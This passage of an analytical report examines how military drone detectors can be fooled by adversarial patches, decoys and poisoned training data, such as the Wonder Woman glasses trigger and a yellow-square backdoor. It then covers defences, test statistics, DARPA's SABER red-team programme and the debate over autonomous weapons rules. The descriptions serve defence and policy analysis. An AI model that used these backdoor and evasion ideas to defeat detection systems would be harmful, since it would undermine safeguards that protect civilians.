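Another approach is to make the detector itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each training picture, software computes the change that would do the most damage within a set limit, such as a small alteration to every pixel. The model then learns to give the altered picture its correct label. In mathematical terms, the developers look for:

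*the model settings that minimise the average of the worst loss an allowed change can cause*

Training a model on attacks takes about eleven times as much computing as usual if the software needs ten steps to compute each attack. The model may also become less accurate on ordinary data. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack* reports this trade-off in a forecasting model retrained on the paper's own attacks.

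Adversarial training can help more broadly by steering a model away from fragile details and towards features closer to those people use, the researcher Andrew Ilyas told Communications of the ACM. But it prepares a model only for the kinds of change that its developers include. A model trained on small pixel changes may still be fooled by a large patch, and one trained on patches by zebra stripes. The RAND team that attached a metal reflector to vehicles in radar images restored nearly all of the detector's performance by retraining, because the team knew what the reflector looked like. Training can help a model recognise decoys only if they differ from real targets in the image.

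Researchers have often thought a model was robust only because their test attacks were weak. Bharadwaj's *Breaking and Fixing Autonomous Cyber-Physical Tactical Systems* cites a 2020 paper in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 recently published defences. The designers had tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are made with the defence in mind, but their attacks were too weak. The same mistake made the Swin model look immune to patches until Shrestha and colleagues corrected their calculation.

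### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Certified defences try to end this cycle by proving that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. The best-known method for small pixel changes is randomised smoothing. Software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the label the model gives most often. A small deliberate change has little effect because the noise largely drowns it out.

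In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how large a change such a system can withstand:

*R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))*

*R* is the certified radius, and changes smaller than *R* cannot alter the label. *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p₁* is the probability of the most common label under that noise, and *p₂* is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Software estimates the probabilities from a sample, so it uses a cautiously low value for *p₁* and a cautiously high one for *p₂*.

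Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise strength is 0.25, and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies "launcher" and the other 10% "lorry". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. The attack size to compare with this radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture.

By that measure, a radius of 0.32 is tiny. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels, it allows each colour value to change by less than a tenth of a step on the usual 256-step scale. A patch of only 10 by 10 pixels that changes each colour value by half its range measures 8.7, or 27 times the radius. Stronger noise would increase the radius but also obscure more of the launcher. The method is also slow, since making 1,000 noisy copies of each frame would mean running the model 30,000 times a second for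 ordinary video. The proof applies to a classifier that gives one label to a whole picture, so a detector that has to find and box several objects needs a more complicated version.

Even a much larger radius would not help against a decoy, because randomised smoothing guarantees only that small changes to an image won't change the model's label, and a decoy doesn't work by altering an image. If the model labels an inflatable launcher "launcher", the method can certify only that small changes won't alter that wrong label. Physical attacks in general fall outside such limits, because a change small enough to fit within them would be nearly impossible to print or project, as Man and colleagues note.

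Certified defences against patches assume a limit on the patch's area, not on how much it changes the pixels it covers. One method, masking, runs the detector on many copies of a frame, each with a different square blacked out, and keeps any launcher found in any copy. The squares overlap so that wherever a patch up to a certain size sits, at least one square covers it completely, and the attacker can't affect that copy. So if the detector can find a launcher in the clean frame wherever the black square falls, no single patch up to that size can hide it.

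For a frame 640 pixels across and patches of up to 64 pixels, 81 overlapping squares of 128 pixels are enough. At 30 frames a second, the detector would have to run 2,430 times a second, and it would have 81 chances per frame to raise a false alarm. Xu and colleagues object to certified methods partly because they require so much computation, since a vehicle's other software needs the same processor. The squares are also far larger than a launcher only 12 pixels long, so one of them would cover it completely and the guarantee would fail. Masking also fails against stripes over an entire truck, because any square that covers all the stripes covers the truck too.

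### When the software should decline to answer

A detector normally has to assign an object a label from its list, even if the object is unlike anything in its training data. Abstention lets it report the object as unknown instead. One method measures how far the object's features are from those in the training images, and another runs several models and measures how much their outputs differ. If either measure exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the label and passes the object to a person or sends the drone back for another look.

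This could help with a striped truck, as long as the detector draws a box around it. If the stripes prevent the detector from finding any object, it has nothing to abstain on. A radar presence check would cover that case better.

Abstention also adds to the operator's work. In the earlier example with 6,000 candidate objects an hour, abstaining on 2% of them would add 120 items to the 66 alerts, leaving the operator about 19 seconds for each. An enemy could cause more abstentions by painting worthless vehicles in strange patterns. If the system instead drops every object it cannot label, the attacker gets the same result as from a successful patch.

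The boat checks produce no result when the track is too short or when the camera assigns a class that has no model of normal movement. An attacker might therefore do better by making a boat look unusual than by making it look like a fishing boat, unless a person examines every contact the software could not check.

A deception that looks familiar will not trigger abstention anyway. Reifschneider tried three general statistical measures of unusual movement alongside the simple cutoffs. Two of them flagged 12% or less of direct attacks at 15 and 20 knots, and even the best, at about 80%, did worse than the closing-rate check. A boat heading for a berth at 15 knots is suspicious because of where it is going, though its movement is otherwise ordinary, so the software must be designed to take its destination into account. Similarly, a good dummy launcher looks like the launchers in the training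 data, so a measure of unfamiliarity will pass it as normal.

### Different models in one fleet

When every drone runs the same model, a patch that hides a launcher from one can hide it from all. A force can reduce this risk by using detectors of different designs. In the boat study, patches made for one detector hid up to 23% of boats from it, but only 5% to 8% from a detector of another design. If two cameras running different designs watched the same boat, and either could raise an alert, a patch would have to work on both to hide it. Based on these figures, that could happen at most 8% of the time.

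Attacks often transfer between different designs, though, so the designs are not fully independent. According to Communications of the ACM, a training collection shared by many developers can leave all their models open to the same attacks. For real variety, a force also needs different training footage and preferably different sensors, such as infrared cameras on some drones and radar on others.

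Using different models takes money and time. Developers must train, test and update every model, and operators have to learn that two drones may identify the same object differently. If a report from either model is enough to raise an alert, the operator gets the false alarms of both. The fleet could also switch models at random during a mission so that an attacker wouldn't know which one to target. This does little against an attack that transfers well between models, as the RAND team's digital attacks did.

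Ten different image models are little better than one at detecting a decoy if they all process the same convincing picture. An infrared camera might show that the decoy has no warm engine, although some Ukrainian inflatable decoys now include heaters.

### Protecting the data, the model and its updates

All of these checks rely on the vehicle's own software being sound. Man and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with PercepGuard or the computer it runs on, and Dash and colleagues leave attacks on a vehicle's software to other defences. An intruder who can replace the detector or switch off its alarms can deceive the system without an adversarial patch.

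Protection starts with the training data. Developers can keep a record of where each picture came from and who labelled it, have two people label important pictures independently, and inspect a random sample. The chance of finding at least one bad picture is:

*1 − (1 − share of bad pictures)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number inspected. If an attacker has mislabelled 1,000 pictures in a collection of a million, inspecting about 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker needs only 100, the inspectors must look at about 30,000. Comparing labels with later evidence can help too. When troops capture a position and find that a "launcher" was made of plywood, developers can correct every picture of it before they train the next detector.

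Inspection works only if the false example looks wrong to a person. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, who started a DARPA programme on such attacks, describes one that an inspector could miss. Someone adds pictures of Wonder Woman wearing distinctive but almost imperceptible glasses to the training data, and the system learns to classify anyone in such glasses as Wonder Woman.

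The finished model is a file, and developers can protect it with a digital signature. They compute a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single number in the model, and sign it with a secret key. The vehicle checks the signature before loading the model. This stops an intruder from substituting another file, but it cannot reveal poisoning during training, because a poisoned model signed by its developers still passes the check.

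Encryption can keep the model secret while it is stored, though an enemy who captures a working drone may eventually extract the model. Sharifi and colleagues review secure firmware management and lightweight encryption for small drones, whose limits on size, weight and power make it hard to use security measures designed for larger aircraft.

Updates need the same signature, plus a version number that the vehicle will not let decrease. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old, validly signed model that still misses striped trucks. A bad update can spread one fault to every vehicle, so a force can send each update to a few drones first and compare their detections with those of the rest. During this trial, the rest of the fleet will keep missing the trucks that the update was meant to find.

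## What evidence would justify trust

Before a force installs an update on every drone, someone has to decide that the new detector is good enough to rely on. Trust here means justified reliance on a system for a stated task, place and opponent. A team can test whether a detector reports at least 95% of missile launchers on snowy farmland when the enemy uses paint and nets, but not whether it is "reliable" in general. Evidence for the specific claim doesn't justify relying on the detector in a city, or against an enemy with inflatable launchers.

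### Why a good average is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a detector on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Suppose the set shows 1,000 launchers, 20 of them in snow. A detector that finds 970 of the other 980 and none of the 20 has a detection rate of 97%, but it would be useless in snow.

Developers know this problem well. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes detectors for small drones, says in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) that arctic conditions, camouflage and new types of target will make a model worse over time.

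Test pictures also tend to resemble the training pictures more than they resemble the next battlefield. Two frames filmed a second apart are nearly identical, so if developers put one in the training set and the other in the test set, the score partly measures how well the detector remembers its training pictures. The vehicles in a test set usually belong to people who were not trying to beat that detector.

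### How many trials it takes

Suppose a detector passes every one of *n* independent trials. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a detector that seldom fails may simply have been lucky. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all the trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, which gives:

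*upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Showing that a detector fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One or two failures raise the number considerably:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
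| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The testers have to fix the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials after a failure until the figure looks acceptable, the 95% no longer holds.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. A camera collects 3,000 frames of one parked launcher in 100 seconds, but those frames are closer to one independent trial than to 3,000. If each real trial requires moving a vehicle to a new place and flying past it, which takes 20 minutes, 3,000 trials take 1,000 hours. Simulation takes much less time, but the bound then applies only to simulated launchers.

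One successful demonstration provides very little evidence by this measure, because it only lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 95%.

Frequent updates add to the problem, because the bound applies only to the version that the team tested. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, wants to release several new versions of a model within a single day or operation, so that it keeps learning from what the drones film, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. That would help against zebra stripes, but nobody could run 3,000 new field trials for each version at that pace. A practical compromise is to run every new version on a large set of recorded flights. This can reveal that an update has made the detector worse at something it used to do well, but it can't establish how well the detector handles whatever prompted the update unless the recordings include it.

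The bound also covers only conditions like those in the trials. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the bound for fog is about 10%, not 0.1%.

An opponent makes this much more serious. The poisoned detector misses every launcher with a yellow square on its roof. If one launcher in 10,000 has this mark, a random set of 3,000 trials has a 74% chance of including no marked launchers, and the detector may pass with a perfect score. If the enemy then paints a yellow square on every launcher in wartime, the miss rate rises from 0.01% to 100%.

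More random trials are a poor way to find the failures that an opponent would search for, so the force needs a red team to search for them. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this team did not succeed with the time, budget and access it had. The team may also have made a mistake, as the failed attack on the Swin model showed. There is no equivalent of the 3/*n* rule to limit how often a clever opponent could succeed.

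### Checking what the software throws away

Testing before use can't cover everything, so a force also needs to find out what the software misses on real missions. The obvious method is to have people inspect a random sample of the sensor data it discarded.

Random sampling works badly here because misses are so rare among the discarded items. Suppose the software discards 100,000 items, of which ten are launchers. A random sample of 500 contains 0.05 launchers on average, so about 19 in 20 such samples contain none. By the 3/*n* rule, a sample with no launchers shows only that they make up no more than about 0.6% of the discarded items, which could still be 600 launchers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, people would have to inspect about 26,000 items, which would take 72 hours at ten seconds each.

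Targeted sampling draws from places where misses are more likely, such as objects that scored just below the alert threshold, radar tracks that don't match anything the camera detected, and ground where other intelligence suggests launchers are hiding. If 5,000 such items contained eight of the ten launchers, a sample of 500 of them would have a 57% chance of including at least one.

Targeted sampling depends on the software being unsure, so it would miss a boat disguised well enough to score far above the threshold for "fishing." An enemy who learns how the force chooses its sample can also try to make the software confidently wrong. Part of the sample should therefore stay random, and some of it should be raw video, because a launcher that the detector never put a box around won't be on the list of discarded items.

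To estimate the total from a mixed sample, the force scales up each group separately:

*estimated misses in a group = misses found × items in the group ÷ items checked*

If people check 400 of the 5,000 doubtful items and find one launcher, the estimate for that group is 12.5 launchers. If they check 100 of the other 95,000 and find none, the estimate for that group is zero, but the upper bound is 3% of the items, or 2,850 launchers. That many is implausible, but a sample of 100 is too small to rule it out.

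Testers can plant objects when real ones are scarce. Airport security has long used threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the picture was a test. The airport knows how many pictures it inserted, so it can count the misses.

For drones, software could insert launchers into recorded or live video. If the force planted 100 and the system found 90, its detection rate on planted launchers would be somewhere between about 83% and 94%. The force could then estimate how many real ones it had missed:

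*estimated misses = real objects reported × (1 ÷ detection rate − 1)*

If the system reports 45 real launchers and its detection rate is 90%, it has missed an estimated five. This assumes that the enemy's launchers are no harder to find than the planted ones, which is optimistic if the enemy hides them well. Pasting a launcher into the video also doesn't test the effects of the lens, fog or camouflage netting. Driving a real vehicle into the drone's path tests all three, but a force can do that only on ground it controls.

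Planting test objects may improve the human check as well as measure it. In the baggage experiment described earlier, people missed a smaller share of targets when targets were more common. If drone operators responded the same way, test objects would help them find the real ones. Planted false alarms would show whether operators still reject wrong alerts or accept them because of automation bias. The test images need to be replaced regularly, though, because operators who learn to recognise them will score well without getting better at finding real threats.

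Testing airport screeners with a fake bomb image delays screening by a few seconds, but a fake launcher on a commander's map could lead someone to fire a missile at that location. The system therefore has to remove the fake launcher after the operator responds and before anyone can fire. A fault in that step would be worse than having no test.

### From GARD to SABER

In 2019, Hava Siegelmann, who described the Wonder Woman attack, started DARPA's earlier programme in this area, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). GARD funded research on defences and produced open-source tools that let developers attack their own models. But in most published experiments, researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that such results may not reflect how well attacks would work in real operations.

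The current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tries to find out. According to DARPA, the programme is building a red team to attack ground vehicles and drones that the US military could deploy within one to three years. The team will combine printed patterns and other physical tricks with hacking and electronic warfare.

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, argues that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. He told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marks eight places to attack, from the scene that supplies the training pictures to the feed that enters the finished model. He plans two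 exercises:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across rough country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Sensors | Cameras, infrared, satellite navigation, lidar, radar and a measure of vegetation | Cameras and, optionally, infrared |
| What the red team tries to do | Lower the average speed | Make missions fail |

The red team will work with different amounts of knowledge, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Besides the white-box and black-box attacks described earlier, DARPA will try grey-box attacks, with partial access, and "hidden-box" attacks, in which the attacker apparently knows even less than in a black-box attack. Comparing the results should show how much safety a force gains by keeping its model secret, which was very little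 in RAND's digital tests.

DARPA will score the red team with a single number:

*effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)*

Here *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 16, so *P* is 0.8. If *T* and *C* are also 0.8, the score is 1.25. If the team then halves the time and cost but the vehicle slows no further, the score rises 50%, to about 1.88. DARPA's goal for the fourth and last experiment in each exercise is a 40% increase, so the team could meet it without doing more damage. The score makes sense for a red team, because a cheap attack is a bigger threat than an expensive one. But a buyer who wants to know how often the vehicle will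 fail has to look at *P* separately.

SABER's great advantage over most laboratory work is that it also measures the effect on decisions by a human "on the loop", a person who supervises the system and can step in. It will test poisoned data too. However, DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently rather than in swarms, though it left open the possibility of trying swarms. By default, then, SABER won't test one operator responsible for dozens of drones. Improving the defences is also outside its scope, although the red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds.

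DARPA has spread the work among several companies. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). A notice on BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin in the same month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attacks and field tests.

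The programme lasts 24 months. If that period began with the February awards, the ground-vehicle exercise runs until early 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027, so a full set of results isn't due before 2028. Even then, the public may see only part of the results, because participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish. Secrecy is reasonable for a list of working attacks on American drones, but it means that allies, courts and the public will have to accept much of the evidence without being able to check it.

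### What the rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers, but doesn't ban, semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone activates them.

Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* summarises the directive as requiring a weapon to have demonstrated suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no required number of trials. It also requires confidence that the weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. The 2012 version's list of possible causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes jamming, spoofing and decoys. Weapons must also allow commanders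 and operators to exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. The directive doesn't specify how much is appropriate, so it doesn't require a person to see the target or approve each strike.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the department can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when a commander is most tempted to use an untested weapon. It also reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Whether a weapon needs it depends on the definitions, and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

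NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in September, so anyone who relies on the 2023 text should check whether a newer one has replaced it.

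Civil aviation rules are stricter about how many drones one person may fly. In the United States, section 107.35 of the rules for small drones forbids one person to fly more than one at a time, and section 107.31 requires the crew to keep it in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both rules if an applicant shows that the flights will be safe. Drone light shows fly hundreds of aircraft under such waivers. Those drones follow fixed paths over an area the organisers have cleared, so the waivers are not evidence that software can recognise anything.

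These rules depend on a pilot who is responsible for the flight and can see the aircraft. They contain no test for perception software and no requirement to resist decoys or spoofing. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under it, companies would rely much more on automation.

### Asking less of the software

A force that can't collect enough evidence can give the software less authority. Suppose a commander accepts at most a 1% chance that a drone will attack a civilian vehicle on a mission. That chance is roughly the number of civilian vehicles the drone meets multiplied by the chance of wrongly attacking each one. By the 3/*n* rule, the testing required depends heavily on where the drone may go:

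| Civilian vehicles in the permitted area | Highest acceptable error rate per vehicle | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

Keeping the drone away from a busy road helps as much here as making the detector a hundred times better. It also helps against some kinds of deception, since an enemy can't use a decoy to lure the drone into a village it isn't allowed to attack.

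A test in Sweden in January 2026 shows such limits in practice. A drone from a project led by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors searched for targets with Scaleout's software, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The press reported the test in September. Amir (2026) says in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a "human-drawn map". Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports more generally that people set the mission's parameters, including the type of vehicle to attack. The drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished the mission in under 320. It did not need a radio link, though a pilot stood by to take over. The drone is "NATO-backed" in the sense that Scaleout received €100,000, training and access to test sites from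 a NATO programme for new companies, but NATO hasn't ordered it.

In Scaleout's account of an arctic strike demonstration, the software looked for a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle in heavy fog at −18°C. Those are demanding conditions, but the company doesn't say how many runs it made, how many vehicles the software missed or whether it encountered any decoys. The demonstration shows that the drone can do the job, but not how often it would fail.

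A map works as a limit only if the drone knows where things are. Scaleout's drone has no sensor that measures distance directly, so it calculates distance from the size of the object:

*distance = real length × focal length ÷ length in the picture*

where the focal length and the length in the picture are both in pixels. The software looks up the real length according to the label. If a launcher is 12 metres long and the detector gives that label to an eight-metre lorry, the calculated distance is one and a half times too great. A lorry 1,000 metres away appears to be 1,500 metres away, possibly on the other side of the line that someone drew on the map. Scaleout says that averaging many frames brings the position to within one or two metres of the truth, but averaging can't remove a mistake that every frame shares. A false satellite signal can move the drone across the line in the same way.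 A sensible limit therefore includes a margin for position errors, and the drone shouldn't attack at all when its position is in doubt.

Limits on target types also depend on the detector's labels, so they help most with targets that don't look like anything civilian. A large radar vehicle that is transmitting is a much safer target type to allow than a pickup truck.

How much authority the software has can also depend on whether someone can undo its actions. If it wrongly sends a second drone to look at a lorry, the force loses some fuel, but no one can take back a missile. So the software might turn cameras, follow vehicles and request a closer look by itself, but fire only with approval from someone who has seen enough of the evidence to refuse.

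Jamming makes this arrangement harder to maintain, because operators can't approve an attack when they have no link to the drone. The force then has to choose between a drone that returns without attacking and one that attacks without approval. The Pentagon's directive falls between these options. A weapon must stop or get further instructions if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Within those limits, it may not need anyone's approval.

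### Who has to see the target

Governments disagree about whether such limits are enough. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so one objection can block them. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the countries gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

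One argument for requiring a person is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Yet the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Even if a detector correctly identifies a vehicle as a launcher, whether to attack it beside a crowded market depends on who is in the market and how much the launcher matters that day. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex assessments. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that autonomous weapons could make it harder to hold anyone accountable for an attack, because no person made the decision.

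On this view, the person must have seen the evidence, so approving an icon is not enough. The Pentagon's assurance that a human makes every critical decision meets this standard only if that human can look at the video.

Those who accept tested automation argue that waiting for a person can be dangerous or impossible. The Pentagon's guidance cites the speed of future war and its rivals' progress in AI. People also make terrible mistakes with the evidence in front of them, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. If a weapon attacked fewer civilians than human crews did in the same setting, requiring a person to decide would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a good argument where someone has made that comparison, but no military has published one. The same guidance also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

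It is hard to judge from single cases whether AI perception can be trusted. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and believe AI chose the final target. If they are right, nobody approved the target, but a human pilot might have chosen the same petrol station and hit the same wall.

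Critics and supporters of autonomous weapons disagree less than their slogans suggest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position. Neither asks for a person to approve every shot at every kind of target. Supporters of automation accept bounded areas and lists of permitted targets. Much of the disagreement is about whether the limits should be binding and whether anyone outside the military could check that it follows them.

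They also disagree about the risk that no test can measure. A military can collect 3,000 good trials and still not know what a clever enemy will do next. Supporters of automation would accept that risk within narrow limits and correct the software when it fails. Their critics answer that the first failure may kill people, and that a person watching the video may notice a trick nobody thought to test for.

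The strength of that answer depends on the time available. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in under 30 seconds, which leaves an operator little time to study anything. A launcher at the edge of a wood may stay there for an hour, and if the link works, an operator can spend a few minutes on the video before deciding. The case for automatic fire is therefore much stronger in missile defence than against parked vehicles, although the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also assigned to missile defence.
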